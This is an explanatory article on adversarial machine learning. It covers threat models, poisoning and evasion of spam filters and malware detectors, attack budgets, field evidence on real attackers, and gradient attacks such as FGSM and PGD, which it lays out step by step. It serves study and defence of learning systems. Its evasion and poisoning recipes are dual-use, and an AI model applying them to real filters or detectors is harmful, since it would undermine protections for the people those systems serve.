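# The input-only attacker in adversarial machine learning: deception at evaluation time and poisoning at training time

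## Threat models and the path from data to prediction

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. These attacks exploit the learning itself, rather than a mistake in the code as an ordinary software attack does. An attacker can supply bad examples so that the system infers bad rules, or search for inputs on which even good rules fail. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition, road-sign recognition and language models.

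Much of the field assumes an input-only attacker, who can change what a model receives but cannot change the model or its outputs. Such an attacker usually attempts either an evasion attack, which makes a finished model err on a chosen input, or data poisoning, which slips examples into the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Evasion is a form of "evaluation-time deception", which here means an attacker deceiving a model, not a model deceiving the people who test it.

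### From training data to a prediction

The spam filter is one of the field's oldest examples and still the easiest to follow. Someone collects past messages and labels each one as spam or legitimate. These labelled messages are the training data, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where xᵢ describes a message (for instance, which words it contains) and yᵢ is its label. A learning algorithm then looks for the model settings, or parameters θ, that fit D best. Most algorithms do this by minimising a total penalty for wrong answers:

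θ = the value of θ′ that minimises Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ′), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, and the loss ℓ grows as the model's output gets further from the label. Once training ends, θ stays fixed, and the filter computes an output f(x; θ) for each new message x. This stage is evaluation time, also called test time, inference time or deployment time.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studies the naive Bayes filter, which is simple enough to run by hand. Its parameters are word frequencies, which it learns by counting. Each word's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. In a simplified version that ignores absent words, the filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

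Suppose that "replica" appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, which gives it a score of ln 20, or about 3.0. "Meeting" scores −2.3 and "agenda" −1.6 because both are more common in legitimate mail. With a threshold of zero, the filter blocks a message whose only telling word is "replica". If the spammer adds "meeting" and "agenda", the total drops to −0.9 and the filter lets the message through. This is evasion, because the spammer changed only the message x. A more patient spammer could instead target the training data D by sending harmless messages that contain "replica". If enough of them enter D as legitimate mail to make the word equally common in both classes, its score falls to zero and it no longer affects the filter's decisions.

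Those are two of the places where an attacker could interfere. The whole path looks like this:

| Point on the path | In the spam filter | What an attacker could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data D | Labelled past messages | Add messages, edit them or change their labels |
| Learning algorithm | The code that counts words | Alter the code so that it learns something else |
| Parameters θ | The stored word scores | Overwrite the scores |
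| Evaluation input x | A new message | Reword it, pad it or hide content in it |
| Output f(x; θ) | The verdict | Change the verdict before the mail system acts on it |

The input-only attacker can act only on the training data and the evaluation input, and the degree of access varies. In *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) pointed out that real systems collect and process their inputs before the model receives them. Someone who can only hold a printed picture in front of a camera has less control than someone who can set each pixel. Many systems also keep learning after release. When a filter retrains on the mail it receives, its evaluation inputs become training data, so anyone who can send an email can add to D. Attackers can also divide the work. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, study collusion between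 an attacker who corrupts the training data and a different one who attacks the finished model.

Ordinary testing does little to reveal these weaknesses. Developers measure accuracy on messages they held back from training, but the result carries over to future mail only if that mail comes from the same distribution, and an attacker has good reason to send mail that doesn't. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, added that an attacker who finds a single mistake can send the same input repeatedly, so a filter with excellent average accuracy may fail on every attack. Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, considered a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, though someone who searches for it deliberately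 may do much better.

### Goal, knowledge, capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the spam filter, it might describe a spammer who wants to get one particular advertisement delivered, knows that the filter counts words but doesn't know the scores, and can add up to ten words to the message. This limit on the attacker's changes is called the attack budget. In a poisoning attack, the budget is typically a number or share of training examples.

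Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false. If the attacker has no limits, the claim that a filter is secure is false, because the attacker can overwrite θ or rewrite the advertisement until it is no longer an advertisement. If the defender can decide after an attack whether it counts, no experiment can refute the claim. Stating the attacker's limits in advance avoids both problems. A defender might claim, for example, that no change to an image smaller than 1.5 in straight-line distance will alter the model's answer. A successful attack within that distance would refute the claim. An attack that exceeds it but is small by some other measure may expose a serious weakness without refuting the claim.

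Limits on the attacker also make it possible to prove results about attacks. Kearns and Li (1993) studied an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) reports their finding that such an attacker can in general prevent a learner from reaching an error rate of ε if β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a target of 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1), this threshold is about 9% of the data. Without a bound on β, little could be proved, because an attacker who writes all the training data can teach the model almost anything.

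Comparing attacks requires the same care. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that success rates under different threat models or objectives are not directly comparable. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) collects results from earlier studies, including altered spam that bypassed filters more than 90% of the time, synonym swaps that cut detection accuracy by over 15%, and chatbot-written phishing emails that evaded detection in over 70% of test cases. These results cannot be ranked directly because a drop in accuracy is a different quantity from a bypass rate, and having a chatbot write an email requires far less knowledge of the filter than using the filter's gradients to choose synonyms.

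The field describes an attacker's goal by which of three properties, borrowed from computer security, the attack violates. US law, in wording reproduced by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access". For a learned model, integrity means that the model behaves correctly, and an attacker violates it by making the model produce an output the attacker chose. Availability means that the system stays usable, and confidentiality means that the parameters and training data stay secret. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current NIST taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), uses "privacy" for this last property. In practice, integrity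 and availability overlap a good deal, because an attacker who can cause some errors can often cause enough to make the system useless.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers to queries. Many attackers fall between these extremes, and Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently. It matters whether the attacker sees only the model's decision or also its probabilities, and whether the attacker knows which learning algorithm produced the model. Complete ignorance is probably unrealistic. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) notes that even a supposed zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the system performs, and so has some idea of its training data and of which changes might matter.

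Carlini and colleagues justify assuming white-box access with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones with the same capabilities, but the reverse is not true. They allow a defender to keep small secrets that are easy to replace and that an attacker cannot extract through queries. A spam filter's word scores are a poor secret by this standard, because a spammer can open an account with the same mail service, send it test messages and see which ones arrive.

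Model control is the power to write a model's parameters directly. An input-only attacker lacks this power, even if they have white-box access and can read every score in the filter.

### The Barreno taxonomy

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006), from a group at Berkeley, gave the most influential early classification of these attacks. It sorts them along three axes, and the group's 2010 paper refined the scheme. The influence axis separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which do not affect training. The security axis separates integrity attacks, which get hostile inputs past the filter, from availability attacks, which typically make it block legitimate ones. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks on a particular message to indiscriminate attacks on any message of a broad class. Taking the two ends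 of each axis gives eight classes.

Biggio and Roli observe that causative and exploratory attacks are now better known as poisoning and evasion. The terms match closely but not exactly, because in 2006 "exploratory" also covered probing a model for information about its internal state. Today that would count as an attack on confidentiality, which has no separate cell in the taxonomy. Defining integrity attacks as those that cause missed spam, and availability attacks as those that cause blocked mail, also works best for a detector with two possible answers. It is less clear how these definitions apply to a model that sorts images into a thousand categories or writes text.

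The 2010 paper gives a spam-filter scenario for each combination of influence and security violation. In the causative integrity case, a spammer plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and prepares the filter by first sending harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both messages use the same nine words, so a filter that considers only single words may let the pitch through if it has trained on the harmless version as legitimate mail. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it works less well for words that are already strong signs of spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as not spam.

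A causative availability attack makes a spam filter block normal mail. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, which the filter learns to associate with spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a statistical filter, this way in 2008. The targeted version blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, and the indiscriminate version blocks so much normal mail that the user stops using the filter.

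The exploratory integrity case is the "replica" message from earlier, where the spammer swaps suspicious words for synonyms or adds innocent ones without altering the training data. But a garbled advertisement sells less. Dalvi and colleagues include this loss in their model, in which the attacker alters a message only if getting it through is worth more than the changes cost. Spammers have used this attack on Gmail too. Bursztein describes one who noticed that when an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer filled an earlier, invisible one with the names of reputable domains.

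Exploratory availability differs from the other categories. In the Berkeley scenario, a spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a large campaign, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's real mail. This hardly involves the filter's learning, and the 2010 paper acknowledges that such attacks on learning components were uncommon, presumably because there are easier ways to disrupt a service. The category has grown somewhat since then. Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks, which disrupt a neural network's service through queries alone.

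### From spam filters to the NIST taxonomy

Dalvi and colleagues opened the subject in 2004 by treating spam filtering as a game in which each player knows the other's costs and the spammer knows the filter exactly. The next year, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption of perfect knowledge and examined how an attacker could learn enough about the filter to beat it. The first poisoning attacks soon followed, against a system for recognising computer worms in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. Some researchers hoped for a while that complex, nonlinear models would resist attack better than simple word-scoring ones. In 2013 the developers of a detector for malicious PDF files reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear model had succeeded on only 0.025% of samples. Biggio and Roli later attributed this to the use of an attack that suited linear models. Biggio's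 group instead used the gradient, the direction in which changing the input changes the model's output fastest, and showed that nonlinear models were vulnerable too. Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found that gradient methods could make a neural network misclassify a photograph through changes that people barely noticed. They called such images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, who coined the term, now applies it to any input that an attacker designs to make a model err, however large the change. The finding drew so much attention that many later papers date the whole field from it, which Biggio and Roli object to. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, and their taxonomy of March 2025 covers both predictive models such as spam filters and generative ones such as chatbots.

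## What control of the inputs allows and forbids

Nearly all the attacks in this history reach the model through its data. An input-only attacker can replace the training data D with an altered version D′, and the evaluation input x with an altered version x′. The defender's learning algorithm H turns the training data into parameters, θ′ = H(D′), and the model computes the output f(x′; θ′). The attacker controls only D′ and x′, and must choose each from a set of permitted versions.

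### The exploratory and causative games

Barreno and colleagues expressed these limits in 2010 by writing each kind of attack as a game with a fixed order of moves. Their exploratory game, which covers evasion, runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses the learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing evaluation inputs.
3. A training set D arrives from a fixed distribution P_T, and H produces the model f = H(D).
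4. The attacker's procedure uses whatever information it has about D and f to produce an evaluation distribution, P_E = A_E(D, f).
5. An evaluation set arrives from P_E, and each player adds up the cost of the model's answers on it.

Only the first two steps involve a choice. For the spam filter, P_T is the ordinary mail that the filter trains on, and A_E is the spammer's procedure for rewording advertisements, which may include probing the filter with test messages. The cost in the last step depends on the message, its true label and the filter's classification, so it can represent integrity and availability goals, whether targeted or indiscriminate.

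The causative game, which covers poisoning, differs only in that at step 2 the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T, which shapes the training distribution P_T. The attacker can now influence f as well as its inputs, but can affect f only through the data that H processes. In both games, only the defender chooses H, and the attacker cannot edit f or alter its answers before they are evaluated.

A 2006 attack by Newsome and colleagues on Polygraph, a system that learned signatures of malicious code, combined the two procedures. The attacker used A_T to put the same irrelevant features into every malicious sample that the defender would collect for training, so Polygraph learned to treat those features as a necessary sign of malice. The attacker then used A_E to leave the features out of the real attack, which Polygraph failed to detect.

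The attacker benefits from moving after the defender. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that if the attacker had to commit first, any fixed attack method would define a distribution of inputs, which the defender could sample and train on. When the defender commits first, the model has to withstand methods that nobody has devised yet. Real spam filtering is a repeated game in which each side sees what the other did last time.

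### Six capabilities

The games leave open how an attacker gets access to the data or to anything else. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive model might have:

| Capability | What it means | Does an input-only attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some of the training examples | Yes, in a poisoning attack |
| Testing data control | Altering inputs to the finished model | Yes, in an evasion attack |
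| Label limit | Supplying training examples without choosing their labels | Sometimes; it restricts training data control |
| Query access | Submitting inputs and seeing the predicted labels or confidence scores | Sometimes; it adds information |
| Model control | Changing the parameters | No |
| Source code control | Changing the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | No |

Unlike the other entries, the label limit reduces the attacker's power. Query access is partly control of the inputs, because a query is itself an evaluation input, but it also gives the attacker the model's answer.

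An attacker who controls only the inputs can plant a backdoor by adding examples to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that someone who controls the source code can plant one too, particularly when a company outsources its training. A single system can face both kinds of attacker. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. A client acts only through inputs if it corrupts its own local data and then follows the training procedure. If it sends arbitrary updates instead, it has a form of model control.

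### Reading the parameters without writing them

White-box access lets an attacker inspect a model but not alter it. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) separates what an attacker might know from what an attacker might do. It lists the model's parameters only under knowledge, along with the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and any feedback from the model. The actions it lists affect only the training and testing data: how many examples of each class the attacker controls, which features they can alter and how far, and whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes.

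*SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024) formalizes the same idea. It represents an attacker's knowledge as a set of oracles, each of which takes a query and returns information. One oracle returns the model's parameters, another returns its scores for a submitted image, and a third returns only the label. An oracle can track how many queries the attacker has left, but no query changes the model. Oracles are also ordered by how informative they are. The score oracle is at least as informative as the label oracle, because anyone who has the scores can find the label by picking the highest one.

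This precision is useful because researchers use the older terms loosely. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected definitions of "white-box" from recent papers and found that some include knowledge of the training data and others exclude it, so one paper's white-box attacker is close to another's "grey-box" attacker.

The spam filter shows how much an attacker gains from being able to change the model as well as read it. Suppose a spammer can read every word score, must keep the word "replica" (3.0) and may add one word. If the lowest score in the filter is −2.3, for "meeting", the lowest total the spammer can reach is 0.7, which is above the threshold of zero, so the filter still blocks the message. Reading the scores only lets the spammer prove that no one-word attack works. A spammer with model control could set the score of "replica"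 to zero and send the advertisement unchanged.

### Attack budgets

The one-word limit in that example is an attack budget. For images, the budget is usually a limit ε on the size of the perturbation δ that the attacker adds, written ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p determines how size is measured. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of 0.1, an L2 size of 2.8 and an L0 size of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 on all three measures. Of these two changes, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can make only the first, and one with an L0 budget of 1 can make only the second. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it states the measure as well as the size of the attacker's budget.

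Norms suit programs and messages less well, because a single changed instruction can break a program while a thousand added ones may do nothing. The natural limit here is what the changes must preserve. Malware must still run, and an advertisement must still promote its product. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered program as equivalent to the original if both behave the same way on every test in a chosen suite. It relies on tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

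A poisoning budget must specify what share of the training data the attacker controls and how much power the attacker has over the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the defender labels examples by hand, so the attacker may choose an input xᵢ but not its label yᵢ. Spammers had considerable power over labels in Gmail, where they used a button available to every user to report their own messages as "not spam".

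Some attackers fall between these cases because they cannot set a label but can predict it. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on Autograph, a system that generated rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph treated machines that scanned the network as infected and learned its blocking rules from the traffic they sent. The attacker's machine scanned the network so that Autograph would label it infected, then sent traffic that imitated legitimate requests to a particular service. Autograph learned to block those requests.

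### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues classify the limits on evaluation inputs differently, by whether the attacker chooses the starting point and by what must remain true of the result. This gives five action spaces, from the most restrictive to the least.

With an *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker receives a random input and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. The standard laboratory example is a photograph with tiny pixel changes, like those of Szegedy and colleagues. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to meet this condition and found none.

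A *content-preserving perturbation* can be obvious, as long as the content survives. Pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match must evade software that recognises copyrighted video. They crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with the worse picture because they want to see the fight.

A *non-suspicious input* can be anything that looks real to a human observer. For example, a site might ban a group of people. Cameras compare every face with a list, and guards who don't know the faces watch for odd behaviour. Any member of the group may try any disguise that leaves a convincing, mostly uncovered face. The disguise can differ from the wearer's own appearance by any amount, since the guards never see the wearer undisguised.

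A *content-constrained input* can be anything that carries the attacker's payload. Spam and malware are examples. A spammer can put an advertisement into an image made from scratch to defeat the filter, so there is no original image to measure a distance from.

Finally, an *unconstrained input* can be anything. A thief with a stolen phone can hold any object in front of its face-recognition camera, because nobody else is watching.

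The constraints on an attacker depend on the setting as well as the technique. If a site has cameras but no guards, the disguise no longer has to look natural and the attack becomes unconstrained. Researchers have also hidden commands to voice assistants in innocent-sounding audio, but this is useful only if someone is in the room to hear it and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

### When no real object matches the attack

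An attacker who can set each pixel of an image can usually make a calculated change directly. This is much harder with software and network traffic, because the model receives numbers that another program has extracted from the file or traffic, and the attacker can change only the file or traffic itself.

Pierazzi and colleagues define a feature mapping φ, which turns a real object z into a feature vector x = φ(z). An attack in "feature space" finds a perturbation δ such that the model misclassifies x + δ. To use it, the attacker needs an actual object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, which may not exist. Suppose a spam filter's features are the number of times each word occurs and the total number of words. The attack might find a δ that adds one "meeting" and leaves every other number unchanged. No message has those features, because an extra word raises the total.

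The attacker can get around this if φ is differentiable, as it is inside an image classifier, by tracing the gradient back to the pixels to find how to change them. The φ of a malware detector is usually neither differentiable nor invertible, so the attacker has to search among real modifications for one whose features come close to the target. These modifications tend to cause unwanted changes too. Code copied from a harmless app to add one feature may add several others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. The attacker ends up at x + δ + η, where η is the side effect, and has to check that the model still errs there.

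"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" requires anyone who proposes an attack on a model's inputs to state four things: which modifications are available, what behaviour the modified input must keep, whether it would look plausible to a human analyst, and whether the changes would survive ordinary clean-up before the model sees them. Earlier attacks often failed to meet one of these requirements. One attack on Android malware detection only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could have removed the additions.

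These requirements make attacks harder but not impossible. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that automatically transplants code into malicious Android apps. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a version hardened against evasion. The attack took a few minutes on average to generate each new app. *PAD* (2023), a paper on malware detection, reports preliminary experiments in which side-effect features hardly weakened attacks in a refined version of DREBIN's feature space. An attack that exists only as a feature vector is therefore weak evidence about real malware, though it may still point to a weakness that an attacker can reach by other means.

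### The dispute over small perturbations

Most research on defences has used small perturbations all the same. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers with the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input x with true label y and may add any δ within the budget. The usual score is the model's average error under the worst such change:

error = average over (x, y) of 1[f(x + δ*) ≠ y], where δ* maximises the loss subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

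The term in square brackets is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Gilmer and colleagues argue that this game, at least as studied in defence papers, matches no specific security concern. They found an easier attack for most of the examples used to motivate it. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can use a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate. Malware writers have no reason to start from a random sample in the defender's collection or to limit how many features they alter. Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel looks subtle, but for most photographs it is a large change under any of these norms.

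Gilmer and colleagues also tested a leading defence that nobody had yet broken on handwritten digits within its L∞ budget of 0.3. When they ignored the budget and changed only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of six queries to cause an error. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the standard rules apply to deployed vision models.

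The reply is that small perturbations were a deliberate simplification. Goodfellow, also an author of the critique, had earlier proposed them with two colleagues as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Measuring errors on new inputs normally requires somebody to label them. If ε is so small that no permitted change can alter the true class, every image within that distance has the same label as the original, and a computer can do the checking. This gives a well-defined worst case that is the same for every defence. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently), so researchers use approximate searches, which can miss the worst perturbation and make a defence look better than it is. Carlini and others later showed that 18 defences were less robust than their developers had reported.

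Goodfellow also disagrees with the other authors about errors on unaltered inputs. They argue that a defence which increases these errors should count as making the system less secure, since an attacker can submit normal inputs until one fails. Goodfellow, who worries more about mistakes that are easy to find and repeat, would instead weight accuracy on ordinary inputs, a, and accuracy under attack, b, by how often an attacker is present. If an attacker is present with probability p, expected accuracy is (1 − p)a + pb. For one defended model in the paper, the gain in accuracy under attack outweighed the loss on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time and used the type of attack the model was built to resist.

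I think the two positions are easier to reconcile than they look.

A small perturbation leaves the content intact, so an attacker who only has to preserve content can make every change that a norm-bounded attacker can, and many others. Tests with small perturbations can therefore show that a model is vulnerable to the content-preserving attacker, but not that it is secure, because a model can withstand small perturbations and still fail against other changes that preserve content, as the digit classifier did. By 2024 more researchers were studying looser action spaces, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum judged that the original criticism still partly held.

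### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese and colleagues questioned a different assumption, that attackers use gradients. Their 2023 paper grew out of a seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 that system returned uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the team examined a small set of evasive pages and found old tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) lists these as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

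This sample could not settle the question, because it contained pages near the detector's decision boundary and would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. Their evidence bears more on the attacker's knowledge and methods than on the input-only assumption, because someone who blurs a logo is still changing only the input.

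Other parts of the study suggest why guessing might be enough, or why gradients might not help. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the upper ones blocked large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, before most events reached the deep-learning model at the bottom. The verdict combined several layers and was not immediate, so an attacker would have had trouble learning from it. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, which suggests that query counts leave out the time people spend. Researchers rarely measure that time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included human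 effort.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. The researchers recruited them between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities. The anonymous, 43-question survey covered, among other things, who had access to the training data, model, inputs and outputs in one of the respondents' projects. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs but gave them no access to the training data or parameters. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all.

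White-box evasion requires seeing the model, which few organisations let outsiders do, so it was possible in only 4.1% of cases. Without that requirement, the figure rose to 34.6%. Of the participants, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of eleven black-box evasion papers in an earlier survey needed.

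Poisoning research showed a similar mismatch. In 13 of the 16 papers in another survey, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues compared this with the share of training data that participants took from public sources, which an outsider might tamper with. About 30% of participants used no public data, and 20% used some but less than a tenth. Grosse and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10.7% fell in the range that most of the papers had studied. Even these shares are upper limits on what an attacker could alter, since an attacker would rarely control all the public data. However, 48.1% of participants fine-tuned models from third parties, which an attacker could tamper with without touching the company's own data.

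The survey is limited because seventy participants left some questions unanswered, most worked for companies in Europe or North America, and all described only the access they knew about. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the results reflect an earlier pattern of AI use.

Eykholt and colleagues take the criticism further and argue that reviewers accept attacks too easily. One of their examples is a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. Even in the more modest version, the attacker has to know 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. They estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests.

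They also describe real cases where attackers or testers did get what they needed, usually because of a mistake elsewhere in the system. The email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers sent it large numbers of emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores and used the copy to design messages that evaded the original. In China, two fraudsters turned photographs into lifelike moving faces and fed them to a face-recognition system through a modified phone that bypassed its camera. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices. That attack needed full control of the digital input but no knowledge of the model.

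Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the same conclusion. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds such attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributes the gap to common mistakes in the research. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients in its own attack but accepts that a real adversary might use fuzzing, trying many changes and keeping those that work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against network intrusion detectors, because outsiders cannot see the gradients and the features constrain one another. It expects attackers to prefer simple changes that require no queries and no knowledge of the model. It also states that there is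 no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds an argument about how attackers would behave but no new observations of them.

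## Deceiving a trained model at evaluation time

Real intruders may seldom compute gradients, but researchers usually do, because a gradient search is a quick way to find out how badly a model can fail. The search resembles training with the roles swapped. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters θ until the loss is small, while an evasion attack holds θ fixed and adjusts the input. Let S(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker may submit in place of x, given the action space and the attack budget. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do, so the attacker looks for the input that makes the true label y fit worst:

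x′ = the member of S(x) that maximises ℓ(f(x′; θ), y)

In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular label t, and looks for the input that makes t fit best:

x′ = the member of S(x) that minimises ℓ(f(x′; θ), t)

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label, as when someone wants a face-recognition system to return any name but their own. In a targeted attack, the model must return a specific wrong label, as when a thief needs a stolen phone to recognize the thief's face as the owner's. The two are equivalent if there are only two labels. If there are a thousand, the untargeted attacker can accept 999 of them and the targeted attacker only one, so a success rate for one kind of attack is weak evidence of the success rate for the other.

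The attacker's goal is to change the label. The loss is a convenient substitute for this goal because it varies smoothly, so the attacker can tell whether a small change to the input helped even when the label stays the same.

### Many small changes to a linear model

In a linear model, tiny changes to many features can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight, sums the results and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Some weights are 0.1 and the rest are -0.1, and a picture of a cat scores 0.6. The attacker may shift each feature by at most 0.01.

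The best attack lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. Each shift reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The sizes of the weights add up to 100, so together the shifts reduce the score by 0.01 × 100 = 1. The score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, and the classifier outputs "dog".

The effect on the score depends heavily on the direction of each shift. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the shifts would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.03. A model can therefore work well on grainy photographs and still fail against an attacker who chooses the direction of every shift.

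Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If there are n features, the weights have an average size of m, and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the score can move by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n even though the limit on each feature stays the same. With ten features instead of 1,000, the same attack would have moved the score by only 0.01. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. Others had speculated that the cause was extreme nonlinearity.

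Later evidence counts against that explanation, although it became popular. A common type of network is made of many linear pieces, and if the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version would usually lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic is correct for linear models, but it is at best an incomplete account of deep networks.

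### Following the gradient

The attack that came out of the linear explanation works on deep networks anyway. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x; θ), y))

The attacker runs the model on x and computes the loss for the true label. The gradient of that loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓ ℓ, gives, for each feature, how quickly the loss would rise if that feature increased. Training software already computes gradients for the parameters, and extending the calculation one stage further gives them for the input. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, because an L∞ budget lets every feature move by the full ε regardless of how much it affects the loss. Multiplying by ε uses the whole budget, and adding the result to x gives the adversarial input. On the cat classifier, this produces exactly the shifts worked out above.

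Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits whose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. This raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a neural network to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits, though they would notice the change.

On a deep network the gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker computed it, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

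1. Start at a random point within the budget, x₀ = x + a random shift of at most ε per feature.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point, g = ∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₖ; θ), y).
3. Take a small step that increases the loss, z = xₖ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Project back into the budget: xₖ₊₁ is the point in S(x) closest to z.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then, if there is time, restart from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

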